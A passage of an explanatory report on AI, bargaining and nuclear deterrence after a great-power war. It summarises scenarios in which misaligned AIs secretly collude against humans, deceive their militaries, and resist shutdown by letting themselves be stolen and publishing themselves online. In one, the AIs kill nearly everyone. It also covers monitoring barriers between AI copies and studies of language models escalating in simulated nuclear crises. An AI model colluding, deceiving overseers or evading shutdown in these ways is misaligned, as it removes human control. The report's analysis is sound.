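Ideas of fairness may matter a great deal after a war. A might consider 65 fair because it held most of the region before the war, while B might think it deserves 45 because it lost more people. Either settlement would be better for both sides than fighting, but the two claims are incompatible. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) shows in several simulated environments that AI systems with fixed, incompatible rules for dividing gains bargain badly. Systems that can adapt to the other side's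 rule do better, but they are easier to exploit. B's AI could claim to hold a principle that favours B, and an adaptable AI on A's side might accept it.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some goals of a post-war bloc, such as sole control of superintelligence, seem impossible to share. Fearon doubts that such goals often explain wars between states, because rivals can trade other things, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts without fighting. The dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War was harder to settle, but only because custom ruled out alternating kings.

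A lottery would also leave both sides better off than war in the example, on average, if something made the loser accept the result. If A had a 60 per cent chance of taking everything, the draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from war. But if B lost, it would still have its weapons, and fighting would still be worth 30 to it, while honouring the result would be worth nothing. This illustrates why Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

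*AI 2027 Response*, an online critique, suggests that two superintelligent AI systems might prefer a lottery, with the winner eliminating the loser, to a riskier compromise. AI might help enforce the result if both sides could give control of their forces to a system that would carry it out. However, such a system could probably enforce a less brutal deal too.

### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains the best-known description of such a compromise. In the ending where neither country slows down, the American AI, Agent-5, and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, are misaligned in somewhat different ways. In early 2028 they secretly agree to support each other's interests against people. Each still convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries give their AIs more control over factories and arms. By the end of the year, the factories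 are producing a million robots a month.

In 2029, with the United States and China both heavily armed, their AI systems propose a peace treaty that avoids a war. The two countries will replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. But Consensus-1 inherits the aims of the two misaligned systems it replaces, so the treaty is a compromise between those systems rather than between people. Consensus-1 expands the robot economy for a while, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

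The replacement method is designed to work without trust. Both sides gradually switch their machines to the new AI, under monitoring. If one side breaks the deal when the switch is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight both its rival and the 30 per cent of its own machines that now obey the treaty. Once most of a side's machines have switched, they search for any hidden data centres that still run the old AI. *AI 2027* says that people could also use this method if they knew how to make a superintelligence reliably follow a treaty, but that nobody can do that today.

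*AI 2027 Response* argues that the two AI systems may be unable to merge their aims, because an AI's values are part of its whole structure and may be impractical to extract and combine in the time available. The systems might then fight rather than risk creating a successor with different aims. This problem is serious if the successor has to inherit complicated values exactly, but less so if the systems can make a simpler deal, such as dividing territory or computing power.

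The method would face different problems after a war. Consensus-1 runs on new hardware that both sides designed together, so that neither has to trust the other's old chips. If the chip plants were in ruins, the successor would have to run on old hardware that either side might have tampered with. A switch also needs working networks and inspectors who can travel, which might exist in an armed truce but would not after a collapse.

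#### When an uncertain fight favours a deal

One argument that rival AI systems would settle is that neither would know who would win, so both would risk losing something by fighting. An AI certain of complete victory with few losses would have little to gain from a bargain, and its rival could only hope for mercy.

Fearon's work supports this if both sides dislike risk. He notes that they would then both prefer some deals to war even if fighting cost nothing. Suppose the whole prize is 100 and each side values a share by its square root, so that 25 is worth half as much as 100. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning, war is worth the same to A as a certain 36, and to B as a certain 16. Both sides would therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 36 and 84 and B the rest.

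The argument depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. A system that needs only a moderate amount of computing power has good reason to accept a safe share. One that always values twice the resources twice as much will compromise only to avoid the losses of war, and one that cares only about complete control may prefer to risk war. Nobody knows which kind of aims a misaligned AI would have. Both sides also need to be uncertain in the same way. If each is unsure about the war but thinks it will probably win, their uncertainty can prevent a deal, as in the secret weapon example.

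### When AI factions bargain for themselves

An AI faction and the bloc that hosts it can have different interests, so peace between factions need not mean peace between blocs. In AI 2027, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree not to fight, then encourage the arms race between their countries. After a war, two factions might keep an armed truce tense because frightened governments would build more data centres for them. Or they might stop a war that both governments wanted to continue, and leaders would have trouble telling why their AI advised peace.

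*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a scenario with more factions and more complicated alliances. Agent-4 expects its American developer to shut it down, so it deliberately lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The Chinese AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned and decides to cooperate. To prevent betrayal, the two form something like a merged company, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both throughout the Chinese developer's operations. When the Chinese developer freezes its copies too, Agent-4 publishes itself online and offers to help dozens of governments that fear American domination.

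*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* ends in a treaty rather than a victory for one side. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong version, Agent-4 may use no more than 25 per cent of the resources of space, and Deep-1's successor no more than 50 per cent. The rest goes to people, and a superintelligence called Consensus-1 enforces the limits. People survive because the AI systems need an agreement while humans still have some bargaining power.

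Agent-4's strategy might work better in a post-war world, which the scenario does not cover. Governments that had lost a war, or depended on a victor for chips, would have more reason to accept Agent-4's offer, but they would also have fewer machines to run it on.

#### Copies on both sides of a front line

Two enemies could end up using the same model, either because one stole it from the other or because both adopted an openly published one. Whether the copies would refuse to fight each other depends on their aims. If both aim for the same state of the world, such as a particular industry spreading everywhere, they have nothing to fight about. But if each copy's goal is to protect its own users, the copies are enemies if their users are. Each army would also retrain its copy, which could make their aims diverge further.

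Copies that shared an aim would also need a way to communicate. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the developer locks the memory shared by copies of Agent-4 so that they cannot communicate secretly. Two blocs that ran the same AI during a truce would need similar barriers between its copies, and neither could be sure that the other's barriers worked.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

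Researchers have tested how language models act when they advise or lead states in simulated crises. These experiments are more relevant to AI-armed blocs than to rival AI systems, because the models play roles that people assigned them.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear weapons.

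Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, but threats were much more common. The combined share of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The average was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. The difference may partly reflect real policies, since some states rely more on nuclear threats than others.

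The answers were also unstable. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases, and 24 per cent of the questions got both nuclear and non-nuclear answers from the same model. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT and GLM. A bloc would find it hard to reassure its rival if its AI adviser might give a different answer when asked the same question again.

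In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead invented nuclear superpowers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and announced what they intended to do. They then secretly and simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

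Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level, and how often it beat other models with and without a deadline.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
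| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times an accident turned a smaller nuclear action or threat into a full attack.

The deadline results resemble Fearon's commitment problem. GPT-5.2 was restrained when it could keep playing, but became extremely aggressive when it was about to lose for good. In the games about rising and declining powers, models always reasoned that they should act before the balance of power changed. This is less striking because one scenario explicitly stated that the rising power's opportunity might not come again.

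In these role-playing games between assigned rivals, threats rarely produced a settlement. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which included threats. Models sometimes became less violent, but none ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Trust did not reliably help either. Two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Because the rivalries were assigned, the games do not show how copies with aims of their own would treat each other.

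The gap between Jensen and colleagues' 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent is partly due to the number of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 32 choices per game. If players had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, about 48 per cent of games would include nuclear use. The rest probably comes from the design of Payne's games. Players reacted to each other's attacks, and each game had to produce a winner, which makes compromise less attractive than it would be to a real government.

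Earlier studies had broadly similar results. In experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024), summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and newer systems have since overtaken even the models used in the 2026 studies. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which examines how models use messages to signal intentions and build informal rules, explicitly does not claim that such models directly mirror human leaders or states.

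The results on arms control are closer to what a post-war settlement would need. In Jensen and colleagues' study, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with agreements in about 70 per cent of their answers, while ERNIE and GPT cooperated in more than half of theirs. But the models could only choose to cooperate or refuse. When the researchers repeated a small sample of the questions and allowed other answers, the models rejected both options in 14 of 24 cases and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

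## What would hold an uneasy peace together, and what would break it?

The peace after a great-power war would probably depend first on whatever nuclear weapons the two sides had left, because other ways to keep it need inspectors, satellites or trusted machines that the war may have destroyed. It would be most likely to fail if one side believed, even wrongly, that the other was about to find its last submarines or finish a dominant AI. Nearly all the work on stopping rivals from fighting over AI assumes that no war has happened yet, so applying it to a ceasefire is an inference.

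### How the fighting might stop

Suppose two nuclear powers destroy some of each other's bases, ports and cities, then stop firing. Each has used or lost most of its missiles but still has a few submarines at sea. Each has lost data centres and suspects that some of the other's are still running. Food is short and goes to soldiers first, and people on both sides want revenge. The two sides have signed no agreement, and neither government is sure who speaks for the other.

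Governments have no agreed way to reach even an uneasy peace. The political scientist Cimbala recalls in *On Nuclear War* that academics and officials seriously studied how a nuclear war could end during the 1980s, but the Cold War ended before they settled the question. They struggled partly because the policy debate was split between people who thought the weapons were only for deterrence and people who planned to use them.

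Carter (1985) noticed a contradiction in American plans. Caspar Weinberger, then US defence secretary, wanted to be able to end a major war on favourable terms even after nuclear use, which would require commanders to stay in contact with their forces for weeks or months. But American military leaders had also suggested attacking the Soviet leadership, and Carter asked who would then be left to help end the war. Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, argues that attacks on the links that carry an enemy's nuclear orders make uncontrolled escalation more likely, and that the United States has not decided what it wants from such attacks.

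A ceasefire therefore requires each side to have a leader who can still reach the armed forces and whom they still obey. Each leader also has to convince the enemy that an offer is genuine, which is harder now that AI can fake a president's voice. And each side needs some weapons in reserve, because a government that has fired everything has little left to deter the other from breaking the ceasefire. Automated forces would add a problem that Carter did not have to consider. If the officers with the codes for a drone fleet are dead, the fleet might keep fighting after both governments want to stop.

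The war might also continue at a lower intensity. Armies in the field spread out, so many units could survive a nuclear exchange that burned cities. A government that fed its troops before everyone else might keep fighting through a nuclear winter.

### What each arrangement would need

Four arrangements might turn such a pause into a peace. Nobody seems to have assessed how well they would work after a war, so the last column gives a judgement based on the damage described earlier.

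| Arrangement | What the parties must see | What they must be able to destroy | Would the means survive a war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving nuclear deterrence | That an attack has happened, and who made it | Something the attacker cannot bear to lose | Probably, but with fewer weapons and damaged warning and command links |
| Threat to sabotage a bid for dominant AI | How close the rival's AI is to dominance | Data centres, their power supply, or the model in training | Partly: missiles and hackers might, but spy networks and satellites may not |
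| Inspected limits on computing power | Where nearly all advanced chips are, and what they are doing | Undeclared data centres, if inspectors cannot shut them | Partly: new chip plants are easy to watch, but records of old chips may be lost |
| Shared AI that enforces a treaty | Both sides' data centres and main forces | Either side's ability to break the treaty | Unlikely at first, because it needs hardware and networks that both sides trust |

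### Would AI break the second strike?

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that whether AI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds AGI first. If states can still retaliate after a nuclear attack, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, because its rivals can still destroy it. If AI undermines their ability to retaliate, everyone is in danger whoever wins. States would take great risks to keep that ability, and if they failed, fear of retaliation would no longer deter a conqueror.

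Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AI will break deterrence. He expects superintelligence to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right but doubt that this would be easy. Warheads and missiles can work with technology from the 1950s, and nobody can directly hack a weapon that is not connected to a network. Submarines hide hundreds of feet down in churning seawater, which limits how far engine noise and other clues can travel. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack.

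States would also respond. The United States could let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent one. A government could build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends it a coded signal. A weaker state might threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

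These replies, like Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike, assume full arsenals. A war could remove that protection. If a searcher finds each submarine with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of finding all n of them is

qⁿ

If the chance of finding each submarine, q, is 0.8, the chance of finding every submarine in a fleet is 11 per cent for a fleet of ten, 51 per cent for three and 80 per cent for one. Real searches would not be independent, since a method that finds one submarine may well find the rest, so the larger fleet is less safe than the formula implies. Even so, a government that could tolerate this level of detection with a full fleet might be frightened by it with only two submarines left.

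Those two boats might still be enough to deter an attack, because one missile submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Much depends on what the enemy has left to lose. A government whose cities have already been destroyed might fear retaliation less, or it might be desperate to protect its last few ports. There is no precedent for judging which is more likely.

The dangerous countermeasures would probably be more tempting after a war. Authority to launch may already have passed to officers at sea, and a government that expected to lose its last submarines might well build a dead hand. In a country with failing power stations and broken networks, a blackout could then cut off the signal that keeps the dead hand from launching.

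Deterrence also leaves many wars possible. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States enough for it to risk a Russian nuclear strike. A state far ahead in AI could win such wars more often, and might start more of them, without invading any nuclear power. After a great-power war, the two sides might fight through allies over a port or a chip plant in a third country while the ceasefire between them formally held.

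### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a different kind of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate that power or escape control. Because every power knows this, each should be deterred from trying to build one.

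The sabotage would come in steps. A state would first spy on its rival's developers, then secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack data centres or power plants with cyberweapons, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that anyone could protect a large project from such attacks. A deep underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. The three want governments to make the steps clear in advance, put data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

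#### When to attack

The proposal's critics first question what would justify an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so it is unclear which improvement would warrant a response. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) treats the lack of a clear line that rivals can monitor as the proposal's main flaw. It objects that Hendrycks's line comes about as late as possible, and that even developers cannot predict how well their next model will do a particular task.

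Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems keen to test that threshold. A vague threat can make the state being deterred cautious, but the argument is weaker for the state deciding whether to attack, which needs to know when its rival has gone too far.

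#### Whether the attack would work

Computing might also be too scattered or well hidden to destroy. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could train models across many sites, move underground, or rebuild after an attack. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MIRI adds that sabotage would probably delay a project without making it fail. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

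Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the best AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. A developer that tries to hide or harden these buildings will have less time and money for research, so the threat of attack alone can slow it down. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state that fortifies its project and refuses to talk has revealed its intentions.

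#### Whether it would start a war

The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could lead to escalation. The United States said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then depended on both sides knowing that a first strike could not save them from retaliation, whereas MAIM makes a first strike on AI the normal response to a threat.

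Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They argue that agreed steps and inspections would at least make attacks less sudden. They are probably right about the source of the danger, but two governments that keep sabotage plans ready, and must decide when to use them based on poor information, could easily make it worse.

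#### After a war

War would strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others. MIRI's objection about delay would be weaker, because a developer that could not buy new chips might need years to recover from an attack that would have set it back six months in peacetime. But people who have just been bombed have good reason to scatter and hide their computers. A site that drew hundreds of megawatts might still be easy to spot in a country with blackouts, if the other side still had satellites to look for it. Hackers would lose some of their routes into data centres as networks broke up.

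After such a war, attacks on data centres would shock people less, so threats to attack them would be easier to believe. Carrying out those threats would also be more dangerous, because both sides' forces would be on alert and a missile meant to stop a training run could be mistaken for the start of another war.

### Mistakes about what the other side is doing

According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a state that relies on sabotage might see China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service and attack a superintelligence project that does not exist. It might also miss a real project because the important advance was a new algorithm, which satellites cannot photograph. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by R1, a strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for much less than its American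 competitors spent.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 suspicious sites hold a dangerous project, and that an intelligence service flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 dangerous sites and 98 harmless ones, so only about 16 per cent of its alarms would be right. These figures are invented, but any rare danger produces a similar problem unless detection is extremely accurate.

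After a war, worn-out machines would make it harder to tell sabotage from ordinary faults. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training runs are unpredictable enough for sabotage to pass as an ordinary fault. In a data centre with old chips and unsteady power, engineers could also mistake a fault for sabotage. Even if they recognised an attack, AI could have disguised its source by imitating another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter without anyone knowing who did it. That may be true of a state considering a bid for dominance, but a victim that wrongly blamed its old enemy might resume the war.

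Leaders would have to judge both whether a rival's breakthrough is real and how much it matters. In another RAND exercise, players imagined that China had reached AGI first. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether such a lead would last. Whether they thought it would last affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable.

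### Inspected limits on computing power

Inspections would replace some of this guesswork, but rivals have to agree to them first. MIRI argues that it is circular to expect the threat of sabotage to force a rival to accept inspectors. If a state needs inspectors to detect when its rival crosses a line, it cannot credibly threaten to attack over that crossing before they are in place. A ceasefire might avoid this problem, because both sides could make inspections a condition of stopping the war.

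MIRI would set the limits much earlier, on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where inspectors could see violations long before anyone had a dangerous model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI work an "Off Switch". MIRI wants governments to build it before they agree on when to use it. It thinks a standoff based on sabotage would be stable only if each side could see much of the other's work. Each side would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in the other's spies, and that level is hard to maintain deliberately.

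*Superintelligence Strategy* describes several tools that would help, although it proposes them mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and smugglers. Officials would license every sale of an advanced chip, watch data centres through cameras that reveal tampering, and check that chips reported as dead no longer work. A chip can also estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points, and could lock itself if someone moved it to a forbidden country.

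A war would make all of these tools less reliable. Sales records would be out of date, and the networks that carry the timing signals might be down. Small errors would matter. If a bloc began with five million advanced chips and inspectors could not account for 2 per cent of them, 100,000 might be in a hidden data centre. That is about six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3, though the hidden site would also need power and cooling.

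The problem would shrink over time if inspectors controlled the supply of new chips. At a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, the hidden stock would fall to about 60,000 chips after ten years. The first chip plants to reopen would therefore be the best place for inspectors to start. With so few plants running, limits on chip-making could be easier to check than they would be today, as long as neither side was willing to fight to break those limits.

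### A shared AI that enforces a treaty

Few people have worked out how an AI could police a treaty between enemies. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, comes closest to a practical design. It describes AI inspectors that would examine a data centre's code and commands on site, then report only whether it was building a forbidden model, so that no foreign official learned its secrets. The paper calls this speculative, and AI Frontiers objects that such inspectors might not exist until AI has passed the point at which rivals need them. The paper also mentions joint off-switches as a shared alternative to sabotage, but does not explain how they would work.

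A full enforcer would need much more power, because it would have to watch both sides' forces and be able to shut down their computers or punish them in some other way. If it were misaligned, the two governments would have handed it the means to rule them, as happens with Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*.

One safeguard would be to run a separate copy of the AI in each country, under joint guard, and require both copies to agree before either could act. This would prevent a tampered copy from attacking on its own. But either side could block enforcement by corrupting the copy on its own territory, and requiring agreement would not catch a fault that both copies shared. It would be more sensible to begin with AI that only inspects and reports violations, and to let people decide how to respond. Even this would have to wait until the two sides had hardware they both trusted, so it could hardly hold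 the ceasefire together in the first months.

### Riding out the danger

Another approach is to depend less on what the rival does. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons, in addition to the resilient AI industry mentioned earlier. The strategy's first aim is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and its second is to leave future leaders as many options as possible. It does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The idea comes partly from developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

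Mazarr proposes a similar plan called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would prepare to withstand attacks by dispersing and hiding AI facilities, improving cybersecurity, and training people to keep essential services going when systems fail.

These plans conflict with MAIM over data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want them exposed so that a rival can always stop a bid for dominance, while Mazarr wants them protected so that nobody is tempted to strike. The choice depends largely on how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years of testing and manufacturing before discoveries become useful. If he is right, a state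 that falls behind has time to recover. But if automated research produces a sudden leap, protected data centres could let the leader finish before anyone could interfere. Mazarr admits that leaders who expect such a leap may act on that belief even if they are wrong.

After a war, resilience would be the easiest of these policies to adopt, because governments would scatter and protect what they had left without any treaty. But resilience takes spare parts, reserve power and factories, so a poor country could not withstand much, and the side with fewer of these would still have reason to fear the other. A rival also could not tell from concealed data centres whether a state meant to survive an attack or prepare one.

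Resilience alone would not settle how people are to live with advanced AI. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that settling that requires both a system in which humans keep meaningful agency and enough stability between rivals to build it. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise treats its standoff as temporary rather than lasting for decades. A ceasefire that held for a few years could give governments time to negotiate, but only if they had some way to talk.

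### Contact between the United States and China

The United States and China had begun to create a channel for AI incidents by October 2026. The United States announced it on 25 September, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

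The channel's name suggests that it is for peacetime emergencies, such as an AI system that escapes control and attacks both countries. It could be very useful in such an emergency, since RAND's players wanted this kind of contact when they faced a rogue AI. But it may fail in a war, when each side is trying to destroy the other's communications.

The first hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to keep a crisis from becoming a war. American officials thought a nuclear war would probably start by accident or misunderstanding (Stanley Center for Peace and Security, 2020). In June 1963, shortly before the two governments signed the hotline agreement, President Kennedy said a direct link could help them avoid dangerous delays and misreadings of each other's actions.

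The Institute for Security and Technology's *Why do we need crisis communications* warns that bombs, cyberattacks or jamming could disable existing hotlines in a war, and that AI-generated audio and video could make messages harder to trust. The institute is developing CATALINK, an additional system that leaders could use before, during and after a nuclear war. *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), also from the institute, describes the system's main device, the Puck, as a simple, robust terminal on an open-source platform that would send text messages within minutes. An open design might help enemies trust the device because each could check it for hidden flaws.

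CATALINK was still at the planning stage and would solve only part of the problem Carter raised in 1985. A message from one government could end the fighting only if it reached someone on the other side whom the surviving submarine crews, armies and machines would obey.

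## Would AI help or hinder recovery?

AI would probably help most after a war that left electricity and communications working and left people who could check its advice. After a full collapse, it would be more like a reference book that answers questions. It could do serious harm if people had forgotten how to manage without it, or if many settlements followed the same bad advice. Researchers have tested small AI models on phones and larger ones as laboratory helpers, but in functioning societies, so the results are only a rough guide to a post-war world.

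### Recovery without AI

Sienicki and Sienicki judge recovery by whether societies keep or regain the abilities that a viable civilisation needs, even if their institutions and technology differ from those of the old world. By that standard, a collapse that lasts for centuries can still be recoverable.

In the first weeks, survivors need clean water, food, warmth and treatment for injuries. Shops, warehouses and fuel tanks can supply much of this, but nobody will refill them. In the first years survivors have to produce food again, and over the following decades they have to replace machines as they wear out and train people to run them.

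The researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied the early stages in a 2020 essay on whether the collapse of civilisation could wipe out humanity within a few decades. One of her scenarios, which resembles a full nuclear exchange, kills 90 per cent of people, wrecks infrastructure and brings years of severe cold. The 800 million initial survivors then face famine and violence, and her best guess is that the population falls to between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions. Leftover supplies last from about a year to a decade or more, probably nearer the lower end because people fight over them. She calls this the grace period because it gives survivors who can't farm time to learn.

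Survivors' access to food would depend heavily on where they live. Rodriguez cites models of a war between the United States and Russia in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5 to 10 °C in the Southern. Farming might continue in Australia and New Zealand, and possibly in South America and central Africa. Elsewhere, for at most a decade, survivors would have to fish or find food that does not depend on warm weather.

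Rodriguez considers extinction very unlikely in this case, partly because survivors would live in scattered groups, and one could die out without the others. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation assumes that one group's fate does not affect another's, and she acknowledges that the risk is higher if the groups face the same dangers.

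#### Rebuilding industry

In a draft from 2019 and 2020, published about two years later, Rodriguez asks how long people reduced to hunting and gathering would take to rebuild industry. She expects farming to return within years once the climate allows it. Her best guess for the step from farming to industry is 10,000 years if history ran again, or 90,000 if the British industrial revolution was a lucky accident. She then estimates how much the remains of the old world would speed this up.

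| What differs from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, but fewer easily reached resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | about 2.7 to 90 times |

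Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her best-case range of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by them gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

These figures are very uncertain. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong. She also now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she used to, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for millennia. The result also depends heavily on the row about institutions, which she calls very speculative. If surviving institutions made no difference, the best-case range would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

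Rodriguez's calculation does not include AI. If AI doubled the value of surviving knowledge, her best-case times would halve, but no existing computer would last long enough for that. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year, fewer than one in a hundred would still work after a century. AI's best chance to shorten recovery would therefore come in the first few decades, by helping people keep enough farming and industry to avoid ever falling back to hunting and gathering. She thinks recovery becomes much harder once everyone who ran the old systems has died. Those people could also make the best use of AI, and they would die out at about the same time as the hardware failed.

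#### Would the population recover?

*Population After a Catastrophe*, by a researcher at CEARCH, argues that the world's population would probably never return to its present level, because people used to small families would keep having them, even in a poorer world, and birth rates would fall further as living standards recovered. If a war left a billion people and each woman had four children who survived to adulthood, the population would double every generation and reach 8 billion after three. If it instead grew as slowly as it did between 1000 and 1500, this would take about 2,000 years.

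This argument applies better to a catastrophe that spares rich countries than to a nuclear winter. Many survivors of a nuclear winter would probably be subsistence farmers in the Southern Hemisphere, who tend to have larger families. The report's broader concern still applies, because a small population can support fewer specialists. Rodriguez describes the "Tasmanian effect", in which a skill fades in a small community because there are few teachers and most pupils become less skilled than their teacher. A working AI tutor could slow this loss, because its answers would not get worse from one generation to the next.

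### What AI could do, and what it would need

Nobody seems to have worked out which of these jobs AI could still do after a major war. The table gives rough judgements based on what each job involves.

| Job | Hardware and power | Network and other needs | Would a small offline model do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing out food and fuel | A laptop, tens of watts | Radio or messengers, and honest counts of stocks | Partly; ordinary planning software is better at the sums |
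| Choosing crops in a nuclear winter | A laptop, or a data centre for new climate forecasts | Local weather records, soil tests and seed | Partly; it could explain tables that experts prepared |
| Restarting a power grid | Control-room computers with backup power | Sensors, remote switches, radio and engineers | No; this needs specialised software and live data |
| Medical advice | A phone, a few watts | No network, but someone to examine the patient, and drugs | For simple problems, if someone has checked its sources |
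| Teaching engineering | A phone or laptop; servers for difficult design work | Tools, materials and time to practise | Partly; it can explain a job but not do it |

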